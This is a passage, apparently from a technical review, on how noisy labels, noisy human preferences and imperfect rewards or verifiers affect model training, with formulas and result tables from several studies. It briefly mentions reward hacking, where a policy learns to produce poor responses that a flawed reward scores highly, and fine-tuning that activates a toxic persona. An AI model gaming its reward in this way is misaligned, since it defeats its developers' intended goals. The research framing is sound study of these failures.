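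$$\text{teacher's error}=\|e_{\parallel}\|^2+\|e_{\perp}\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

The student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and $A$ is 2. If the student can represent 1 unit of that error, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent 4 units, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's. The same student can therefore end up with very different errors when trained by two equally accurate teachers.

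Given plenty of data, random errors are mostly something a student cannot represent, but it can represent a systematic error that depends on a feature it has learned well. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can determine in general which teacher is better for a student, because the same teachers' predictions are compatible with different ground truths. Choosing the better teacher therefore requires some correct labels, though often only a few.

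*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied spurious correlations, a common source of systematic error. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely on the background. The paper analysed a regression model in which a minority of examples break such a pattern. If the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the data that the teacher labels, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough labels. The gain shrinks as the difference between the two shares grows, and more labels may not restore it. In the paper's experiments on images, it helped to retrain the student on the examples where it was most confident.

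### Too much training undoes the gain

As with fixed random errors, a student can learn the correct pattern before it fits its teacher's mistakes. In Oh and colleagues' simulation with 20,000 examples, the student was almost perfectly accurate early in training, but its accuracy on new inputs fell as it fitted the wrong labels. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, the gradients from those labels become small and the gradients from the wrong labels start to dominate.

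Burns and colleagues found that this can happen within a single pass over the data. The student is trained throughout to imitate the same teacher, so it can learn patterns in the teacher's labels without seeing any example twice. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against correct labels would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

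Imitation also affects calibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's calibration error can't be far from the teacher's if their predictions are similar. With two classes, their bound amounts to

$$|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the average KL divergence between their predictions. A divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.10, and 0.1 allows 0.31, so the bound says little unless the student imitates the teacher closely. It also doesn't show whether the student will be better or worse calibrated.

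In these experiments, small language models learned from teacher models to choose the more harmless of two responses. With more passes over the data, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards those of their teachers. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually became less accurate than its teacher, the much smaller GPT-2-Base. Because the teachers happened to be well calibrated, extra training improved the students' calibration even as it reduced their accuracy. With an overconfident teacher, it would probably have worsened both.

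### Which errors to remove first

Both lines of research suggest addressing wrong answers that share a pattern before isolated, unrelated mistakes, especially where the data contain few correct answers to the same kind of question. Reviewers may usually work in the reverse order, since isolated mistakes often look odd enough to notice, while a consistent error can look like an intended style.

Counting errors doesn't show whether they follow a pattern. If a dataset has 20 topics with 300 examples each, and every answer on one topic is wrong, a random check of 100 examples finds about five errors, the same as if 5 percent of all answers were wrong at random. The difference appears only when the reviewer sorts the errors by topic. Sorting them by source, annotator, format and length can also reveal patterns. In one of their tests, Burns and colleagues gave wrong labels to the longest prompts,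 and student models picked up that pattern much faster than a weak model's ordinary errors. Reviewers can also train a simple classifier to predict from the input which of the checked answers are wrong. If it beats chance on examples it has not seen, the errors are at least partly systematic.

When a model (the teacher) supplied the labels, filtering them by its confidence is an easy first step. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) recommends dropping low-confidence labels because this lowers the error rate. But a teacher can be confident in its systematic errors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was right. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. The teachers scored 43.1 percent (for OLMo2-13B) and 52.6 percent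 (for Qwen3-14B).

| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The students were already far better than their teachers before training, so beating the teacher proves little here. Training on correct labels is the more useful comparison, and the trust filter almost matched it, while the confidence filter did not. The trust filter needs some correctly labelled data from a similar task, and it worked less well when the task format changed.

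For bad advice, influence scores can help reviewers decide what to read first, but they don't replace removing the whole group, since dropping the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by only about five points. If the group can't be removed, adding correct answers to the same kind of question is probably better than adding unrelated good conversation. In the recipe dataset, that would mean adding safe fish recipes, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test.

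Developers also need to test the trained model with prompts that copy the topics and formats of each part of the training data. For the fish recipes, these would be questions about the sea, and for insecure code, ordinary questions that ask for an answer as a Python string. Developers with access to the model's activations can also track features such as the toxic persona, which became more active when 5 percent of the training answers were wrong, even though the standard questions still revealed no problem.

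## Reward models trained on noisy human preferences

Much alignment data records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred, instead of providing answers to copy. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a single number, its reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses with high rewards. DPO, the method used to train the 4chan models to be less toxic, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on these choices. Both methods need a formula that links choices to rewards, and under the usual formula some disagreement among annotators is useful information.

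### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If responses $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}},\qquad h=r_a-r_b$$

The predicted preference depends only on the gap $h$ between the two responses' rewards. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73 percent of annotators prefer $a$, and a gap of 3 means that 95 percent do. Training minimizes $-\ln P$ for the recorded choices, which is two-class cross-entropy with the gap as the logit. DPO uses the same loss but defines a response's reward as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and its starting version give to the response, and $\beta$ is a constant.

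If a share $q$ of annotators prefers $a$, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a hundred votes split 70/30, that is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If the dataset's owner replaces those votes with the majority choice, every label favors $a$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 0.85. The replacement discards the thirty dissenting votes, which were the only evidence that $a$ is slightly rather than vastly better.

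Most preference datasets have just one vote per pair, so disagreement among annotators shows up only across many similar pairs. A reward model can still learn the right reward gap between two responses if it averages over those similar pairs. If it memorizes each pair instead, it widens every gap without limit in favor of the chosen response, even where the single vote was a minority view.

### Mistakes and biases

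Annotators also make plain mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. If this happens at random with probability $e$, the recorded share is $(1-e)q+e(1-q)$. With a flip rate of 10 percent, a 70/30 split becomes 66/34 and a unanimous choice becomes 90/10. Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. The better response still wins more votes as long as $e$ is below one half.

Annotator bias can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose annotators prefer longer responses, so that every extra hundred words adds 0.5 to a response's apparent reward. If one response is better by 0.5 but 200 words shorter, its apparent reward is 0.5 lower than the other's, and 62 percent of annotators choose the worse response. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly by learning to reward length, and more votes only make this biased estimate more precise. Correcting for random flips does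 not remove the error, because it is systematic.

It isn't always clear whether a minority vote is a mistake. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user wants to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, so almost everyone should prefer the other response. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers reassurance. The paper treats practical help as the true preference and counts votes for reassurance as noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same votes would simply mean that the gap between the two responses' scores is small.

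### Estimates of the noise rate

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that between 20 and 40 percent of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy, meaning that the label differs from a reference such as an expert's choice. The estimates it cites include 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers and 21 to 37 percent for reward models used as annotators.

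Such figures mix mistakes with honest disagreement. If opinion on a pair is split 70/30, two careful people will disagree about it 42 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues also used simulations to show how large this effect could be. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and simulated annotators who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in scores divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, which is the Bradley–Terry model itself, these annotators picked the lower-scoring response in 20 to 25 percent of pairs of summaries and almost 30 percent of pairs of chat responses. So if a label counts as wrong whenever it favors the lower-scoring response, a quarter of a dataset's labels could be wrong even though no annotator made a mistake.

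Another method of identifying wrong labels gives very different estimates of how many there are. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Like the algorithm in Northcutt and colleagues' audit of test sets, Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Flagged |
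|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Many of the flags may be false alarms, as about half were in that audit. The HH-RLHF figure may also be inflated. It covers 321,600 labels, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report, which suggests the tool judged each response separately. A good response can lose to a better one, so "chosen" or "rejected" is hard to predict from one response alone. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites a lower estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the same dataset.

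### How quickly flips do damage

In their 2024 experiments, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and another to chat. They had each model write eight responses per prompt, grouped these into four pairs, and used the large reward model to choose the better response in each pair. Then they corrupted the choices in one of three ways: flipping them at a fixed rate, drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula at a chosen temperature, or adding Gaussian noise to the rewards before comparing them. After DPO, they measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

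Noise lowered the win rate in every case, and the three types of noise had similar effects at equal rates. Ten more percentage points of noise reduced the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. The trained models still beat the starting models at 45 percent noise but did slightly worse than them at 50 percent, where the labels are random.

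The shrinking margin of correct labels over flipped ones helps explain the steep end of this curve. With a flip rate of $e$, this margin is $1-2e$ of the data. Going from 10 to 20 percent noise reduces the margin from 80 to 60 percent, a loss of a quarter. Going from 35 to 45 percent reduces it from 30 to 10 percent, a loss of two thirds.

Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularization by increasing $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to its starting version, and increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Increasing $\beta$ generally didn't help and sometimes hurt, while more dropout clearly made the results worse.

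Im and Li proved that the damage also depends on how well a model's internal features separate the examples. In their theory, the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new cases stays close to zero until the flip rate $e$ nears one half. Otherwise, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$.

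They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two attitudes an AI model might have. The model's features for agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 units apart for one attitude and 5.1 for the other. Accuracy held up at a much higher rate of flipped labels for the first attitude. A developer can measure this distance before training to see how much noise is tolerable. The theory covers only a limited number of training steps, so it may not hold for a model that goes on to memorize its labels. The task is also simpler than judging free-form responses, because the model only chooses between two fixed answers.

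### Two corrections for random flips

Let $\ell(h)=\ln(1+\exp(-h))$ be the ordinary loss when the reward model scores the recorded winner $h$ higher than the loser. If the label is flipped, the loss should have been $\ell(-h)$, which equals $\ell(h)+h$. Both standard corrections combine these two losses using an assumed flip rate $e$.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, takes a weighted average:

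$$L_{\text{cons}}=(1-e)\,\ell(h)+e\,\ell(-h)=\ell(h)+e\,h$$

This is label smoothing for preferences. The loss on each pair is lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, so the gap can't grow forever. Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the second loss and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(h)-e\,\ell(-h)}{1-2e}=\ell(h)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,h$$

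With $e=0.1$, the conservative loss is $\ell(h)+0.1h$ and the robust loss is $\ell(h)-0.125h$, so the conservative correction discourages large gaps and the robust one encourages them. In the terms used earlier for classifiers, they are label smoothing with strengths of 0.2 and −0.25, respectively.

The robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To see why, add up the two cases. The label is correct with probability $1-e$ and flipped with probability $e$, so $\ell(h)$ has a total weight of $\frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}=1$, and the two contributions of $\ell(-h)$ cancel. These are the losses at $e=0.1$ for a model that gives the truly better response a lead of ln 9, or 90 percent confidence:

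| Loss | Label correct | Label flipped | Average with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| Conservative | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.50 |
| Robust | −0.17 | 2.58 | 0.11 |

The robust average of 0.11 matches the plain loss on a correct label. The next table shows the gaps each loss produces when a model averages over many votes, 10 percent of which are flipped.

| True split | Plain, no flips | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
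|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 100/0 | Unbounded | 2.20 | 1.52 | Unbounded |

Conservative DPO therefore further shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk, instead of undoing the flips. Its advantage is on pairs that a model might memorize, because it stops widening the gap at ln 9, whether or not the label is right. The robust loss never stops widening the gap. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to the gap is that of plain DPO plus $\frac{e}{1-2e}$. Plain DPO's term is at most 1 and fades as the model fits the label, but the extra term stays constant, at 0.125 for $e=0.1$ and 2 for $e=0.4$, so a model that can memorize single pairs will fit wrong labels even more strongly than it would under plain DPO.

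Removing the bias also increases the variance. For a given pair, the plain loss differs by $h$ between a flipped label and a correct one, while the robust loss differs by $\frac{h}{1-2e}$. The variance of the robust loss is therefore $\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$ times as large, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6.25 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of policies, robust DPO needs more pairs than plain DPO with clean labels, by roughly the same factor.

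The correction also requires the right value of $e$. If annotators make no mistakes but a developer assumes a 10 percent error rate, the robust loss turns a real 70/30 split in preferences into 75/25. It turns a 90/10 split into a unanimous one, which puts no limit on the reward gap between the two responses.

### The corrections in practice

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections on a task where the true reward was known. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They flipped 40 percent of the 10,000 training preferences at random. The numbers are average true rewards at the end of training.

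| Method | Clean labels, plain loss | Flipped, plain | Flipped, conservative | Flipped, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels. But the task is easy, and a score of 0.99 is too high to show whether any method could do better.

The robust loss did worse when the flips followed a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a formula to choose which pairs to flip, based on features such as response length. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. Flipping-aware DPO is their own method.

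| Dataset | Flip rate | Plain | Conservative | Robust | Flipping-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

At a flip rate of 20 percent, robust DPO was the best of the three methods that treat all pairs alike. At 40 percent it was the worst on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback it did worse than guessing.

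Flipping-aware DPO estimates a separate flip rate $e$ for each pair from the lengths of the responses. Its loss is $-\ln[(1-e)p+e(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice. This loss can't exceed $-\ln e$, so a single wrong label can't dominate the total. The flips barely hurt the method's performance, but the test favored it because length was one of the features that decided which pairs to flip. Real labeling mistakes may depend on features the method doesn't measure.

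A model can also rank pairs accurately and still write worse responses. With 10 percent of the preference labels in HH_Golden flipped, plain DPO still ranked 93.5 percent of pairs correctly, but its win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model, fell from 87 to 34 percent. Conservative DPO had a win rate of 57 percent and robust DPO 83 percent.

### Filtering and a few clean labels

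Developers can also remove doubtful pairs instead of changing the loss. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their large reward model was confident. A threshold of 80 percent removed more than half of the data, yet it improved results at every noise rate when the noise came from the Bradley–Terry formula or from Gaussian errors in the rewards. Those types of noise mostly affect close pairs, which the filter removes. The filter didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also had an unrealistic advantage because its confidence scores came from the same model that defined the correct labels, and a developer with such a model could relabel every pair.

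SelectiveRM, the optimal-transport method from Pan and colleagues, needs no such model. It looks for labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Optimal transport matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches recorded examples to the reward model's predictions, counting differences in both the content of the responses and their labels. It matches only part of the data and leaves out the examples that fit worst. A response labeled "bad" is likely to be left out if the model rates similar responses as good.

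The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and tested on unaltered ones. They measured $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The filter raised $R^2$ from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But if most long responses have overly favourable labels, those labels agree with one another and the filter keeps them.

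CleanRM, the later method from Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of checked labels, 5 percent of the training data. The chance of a flipped label varies between responses, so a small network estimates, for each response, the chance that it would be labeled "bad" if it were good and the chance that it would be labeled "good" if it were bad. The network adjusts these rates until the corrected labels resemble the checked ones among similar responses. The reward model then trains with a version of the robust loss that uses each response's estimated rates. The table gives $R^2$ on clean test labels.

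| Training on noisy labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Robust loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, bounded loss like Xu and colleagues' | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, robust loss (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the gain over a single rate comes from estimating separate rates, as we would expect when the simulated errors vary by response. Unlike SelectiveRM, this approach could in principle detect a bias towards length, if the checked labels are free of it. The main comparison omits a simple alternative, training on the checked 5 percent alone, so we can't tell how much the noisy 95 percent contributed.

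### Graded preferences

Annotators can also state how strong a preference is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their model learns six thresholds that divide reward gaps into seven ranges, one per label. A single "slightly better" label then indicates that the gap is small, which would otherwise take many votes on the same pair to establish.

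The experiments tested the method with two kinds of label noise. Random noise replaced a label with any of the seven levels, and shift noise moved it up or down one level. Only 3 in 7 random labels favor the wrong response, so the share of reversed preferences is much lower than the share of altered labels. Shift noise never reverses a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie. RewardBench and RM-Bench measure how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

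| Labels altered | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% random | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% random | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% random | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% random | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| 25% shifted | 0% | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| 100% shifted | 0% | 84.6 | 64.7 |

In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, performance with 25 percent random labels matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. They nevertheless write that performance at this noise level matches the baseline. With 50 percent random labels, both scores fell.

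Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, collect similar information without a rating scale. An annotator sees two preferences and says which is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap for the stronger preference above that for the weaker one. When a language model did this annotation, the trained policy wrote better responses but was no better at ranking pairs. They designed the method to capture how strong preferences are, not to resist wrong labels.

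### Has noise ever improved a reward model?

None of these studies shows that noisy preferences produce a better reward model than clean ones. In direct comparisons, the best corrections roughly match training on clean labels, and the other methods usually do worse. The main results for SelectiveRM and CleanRM don't include a model trained on clean labels, so they show only that the methods reduce the harm from noise.

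Two score increases under label noise are weak evidence that noise helps. Shifting a quarter of the graded labels raised the RM-Bench score by 1.9 points but lowered the RewardBench score by 1.5, and Afsharrad and colleagues don't consider such differences meaningful. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the win rate of conservative DPO on UltraFeedback rose from 66.7 percent without flipped labels to 67.8 percent with 10 percent flipped. But the run without flips trained on all 61,100 pairs, while the runs with flips trained on a cleaner subset of 42,400 pairs with clear winners.

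These experiments all used fixed flips, whereas the benefits in classifiers came mostly from label smoothing and flips redrawn at every step. The nearest equivalent is conservative DPO on labels without added flips, because it has the same average loss as redrawn flips. In Xu and colleagues' results, its accuracy and win rate were slightly lower than plain DPO's on UltraFeedback and slightly higher on HH_Golden, with differences of at most 1.4 points. Real preference data may already contain enough disagreement to keep most gaps finite, so extra smoothing has little effect.

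### Calibration of reward models

A reward model is well calibrated if, among pairs where its reward gap implies 70 percent agreement, about 70 percent of votes go to the response it favours. Randomly flipped training votes make the model underconfident about what careful annotators would choose, but testing it on votes with the same flip rate doesn't reveal this. For example, a model trained with 10 percent of votes flipped learns 66 percent for a true 70/30 split, which matches the equally noisy test votes.

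There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated reward models are. Afsharrad and colleagues describe their graded model as better calibrated, based on the size of its errors on RewardBench. A plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 3.83 in favour of the worse response, while the graded model ranked 282 wrongly, with an average gap of 0.50. Making fewer errors is a real improvement, but the gaps are not comparable because the two models may use different scales. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's rewards by eight would shrink its average gap about as much without changing any rankings.

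They also tested whether thresholds fitted after a reward model is trained work as well as thresholds learned during training. The graded model predicted the exact strength of 29.7 percent of new preferences, compared with 16.1 percent for the best model with thresholds added later. However, they fitted the added thresholds to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models, and memorization can inflate the reward gaps on those pairs. A fairer test would rescale each model's rewards on held-out pairs, then compare expected calibration errors on new pairs with several votes each.

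## Reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards

Cleaner preference labels usually make a reward model more accurate, but a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes a response more likely if its score is above the average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below. This difference from the average is called the response's advantage. A wrong score does harm only by changing advantages, and mainly on responses that the policy generates.

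### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to factual questions. They rewarded the answers for relevance, factuality or completeness. The reward models were saved at different points in training, some after only two steps, and their accuracy ranged from 44 to 77 percent. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies.

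This is weak evidence that accuracy itself does harm. The reward models used as final judges were right only 70 to 78 percent of the time, barely more often than the best reward model tested. There are also many intermediate reward models and only one that is most accurate, so an intermediate one would often produce the best policy by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but the reward models that produced the best policies had little in common. Their scores varied more than those of the most accurate reward model for relevance, but less for factuality.

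### Why the spread of scores matters

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose three responses deserve rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A reward model that gives them 0.01, 0 and −0.01 ranks them perfectly, but every advantage is a hundred times too small, so the policy hardly changes.

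The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the reward variance by 1,000 raises the minimum training time tenfold. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can also provably train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. It only needs to score one good response far above all the others, because the order of the rest then hardly matters. The reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

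In their main experiment, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the true reward. Five learned reward models ranked 59 to 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly, and their rewards had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The true reward had a variance of 0.26, and a compressed version that ranked responses the same way had a variance of 0.11.

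Training on the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on the learned reward, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. The early lead probably came from the wider spread of the learned reward's scores and not from its errors, so stretching the true reward might have given the same speed without the later decline.

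Across these reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, but this means little because there were only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had deliberately made one of them both perfectly accurate and slow.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

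Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that some reward errors are helpful in themselves. They analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt. In the simplest case, each response $y$ has its own logit $z_y$, which changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's current probability of writing the response, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. The effect of a wrong reward therefore depends on how common the response is and on whether its reward is above or below the average.

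| Error | Effect on training | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward for a response the policy almost never writes | Its logit barely moves | Benign |
| Wrong reward for a poor response, but still below the average | It becomes rarer anyway | Benign |
| Low reward for a common, mediocre response | The policy moves on to better ones | Beneficial |
| Top reward for a poor response | The policy learns to write it, which is called reward hacking | Harmful |
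| Middling reward for a common, poor response | The policy can get stuck on it | Harmful |

Ranking accuracy can miss the error in the last row. If the reward model gives a poor response a middling reward that is still below the best response's, it ranks the two correctly, but the error can slow training.

A small example shows how a low reward for a mediocre response can help. Suppose a policy has only three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 (the values that Shang and colleagues used in a simulation). It starts by writing them 1, 60 and 39 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.01 + 0.48 − 0.39 = 0.10. If the mediocre response wrongly gets −1 instead of 0.8, the average is −0.98. The equation then gives these initial rates of change:

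| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Change in logit, true rewards | Change in logit, mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 60% | 0.420 | −0.012 |
| Bad | −1 | 39% | −0.429 | −0.008 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises almost fifty times as fast as the best one's because the policy samples it much more often. The best response's probability falls to about 0.03 percent before it recovers. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes roughly 170,000 steps to reach 90 percent, compared with about 400 when the rewards contain the error.

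Shang and colleagues proved that this difference in training time grows without limit as the best response's starting probability approaches zero. The difference also depends on how similar the responses are. If the mediocre and best responses share many features, learning one makes the other more likely, so the mediocre response may not hinder learning the best one. If their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best response.

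Using exact gradients is an important simplification, because a real policy learns only from the responses it samples. In thousands of attempts, it might never sample a response that has a probability of 0.01 percent. Removing the reward for mediocre responses would then leave it with almost nothing to learn from.

### Do the categories predict real training?

Shang and colleagues tested the categories on language models by training four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with another reward model as the ground truth. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average.

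The forgiving version was usually better at predicting which reward model would raise the true reward most, but its rank correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely writes did not consistently help. The theory therefore identifies real effects but doesn't yet give developers a reliable way to choose a reward model.

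The researchers found clearer support in tasks where a program checks the response. Each prompt gave Qwen3-1.7B two constraints to satisfy, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards usually worked.

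In some of the unequal cases, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that when a model almost never succeeds fully, it helps to start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing rewards later.

### How verifier errors weaken the signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train language models on mathematics and programming, uses a program called a verifier to check each response. The verifier compares the final answer with a reference or runs the response against tests, then typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let $a$ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and $b$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects.

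*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. One compared verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

Now suppose that a share $s$ of the policy's responses to a question is right, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether a response is right or wrong. A right response earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the overall average is

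$$s(1-b)+(1-s)a=a+Js,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

Subtracting this average gives the expected advantages:

$$\text{right: }(1-b)-(a+Js)=J(1-s)\qquad\text{wrong: }a-(a+Js)=-Js$$

With a perfect verifier, they would be $1-s$ and $-s$. Verifier errors therefore multiply both by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, $J$ is 0.7. If 40 percent of the responses are correct, the average reward is 0.38. A correct response then has an expected advantage of 0.80 − 0.38 = 0.42, compared with 0.60 without noise, and an incorrect one has 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, compared with −0.40. The policy still moves in the right direction, but training takes about 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as many steps.

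Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common RLVR algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of responses to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses then becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=a+Js$$

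The table compares this gap for a perfect verifier and for one with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$.

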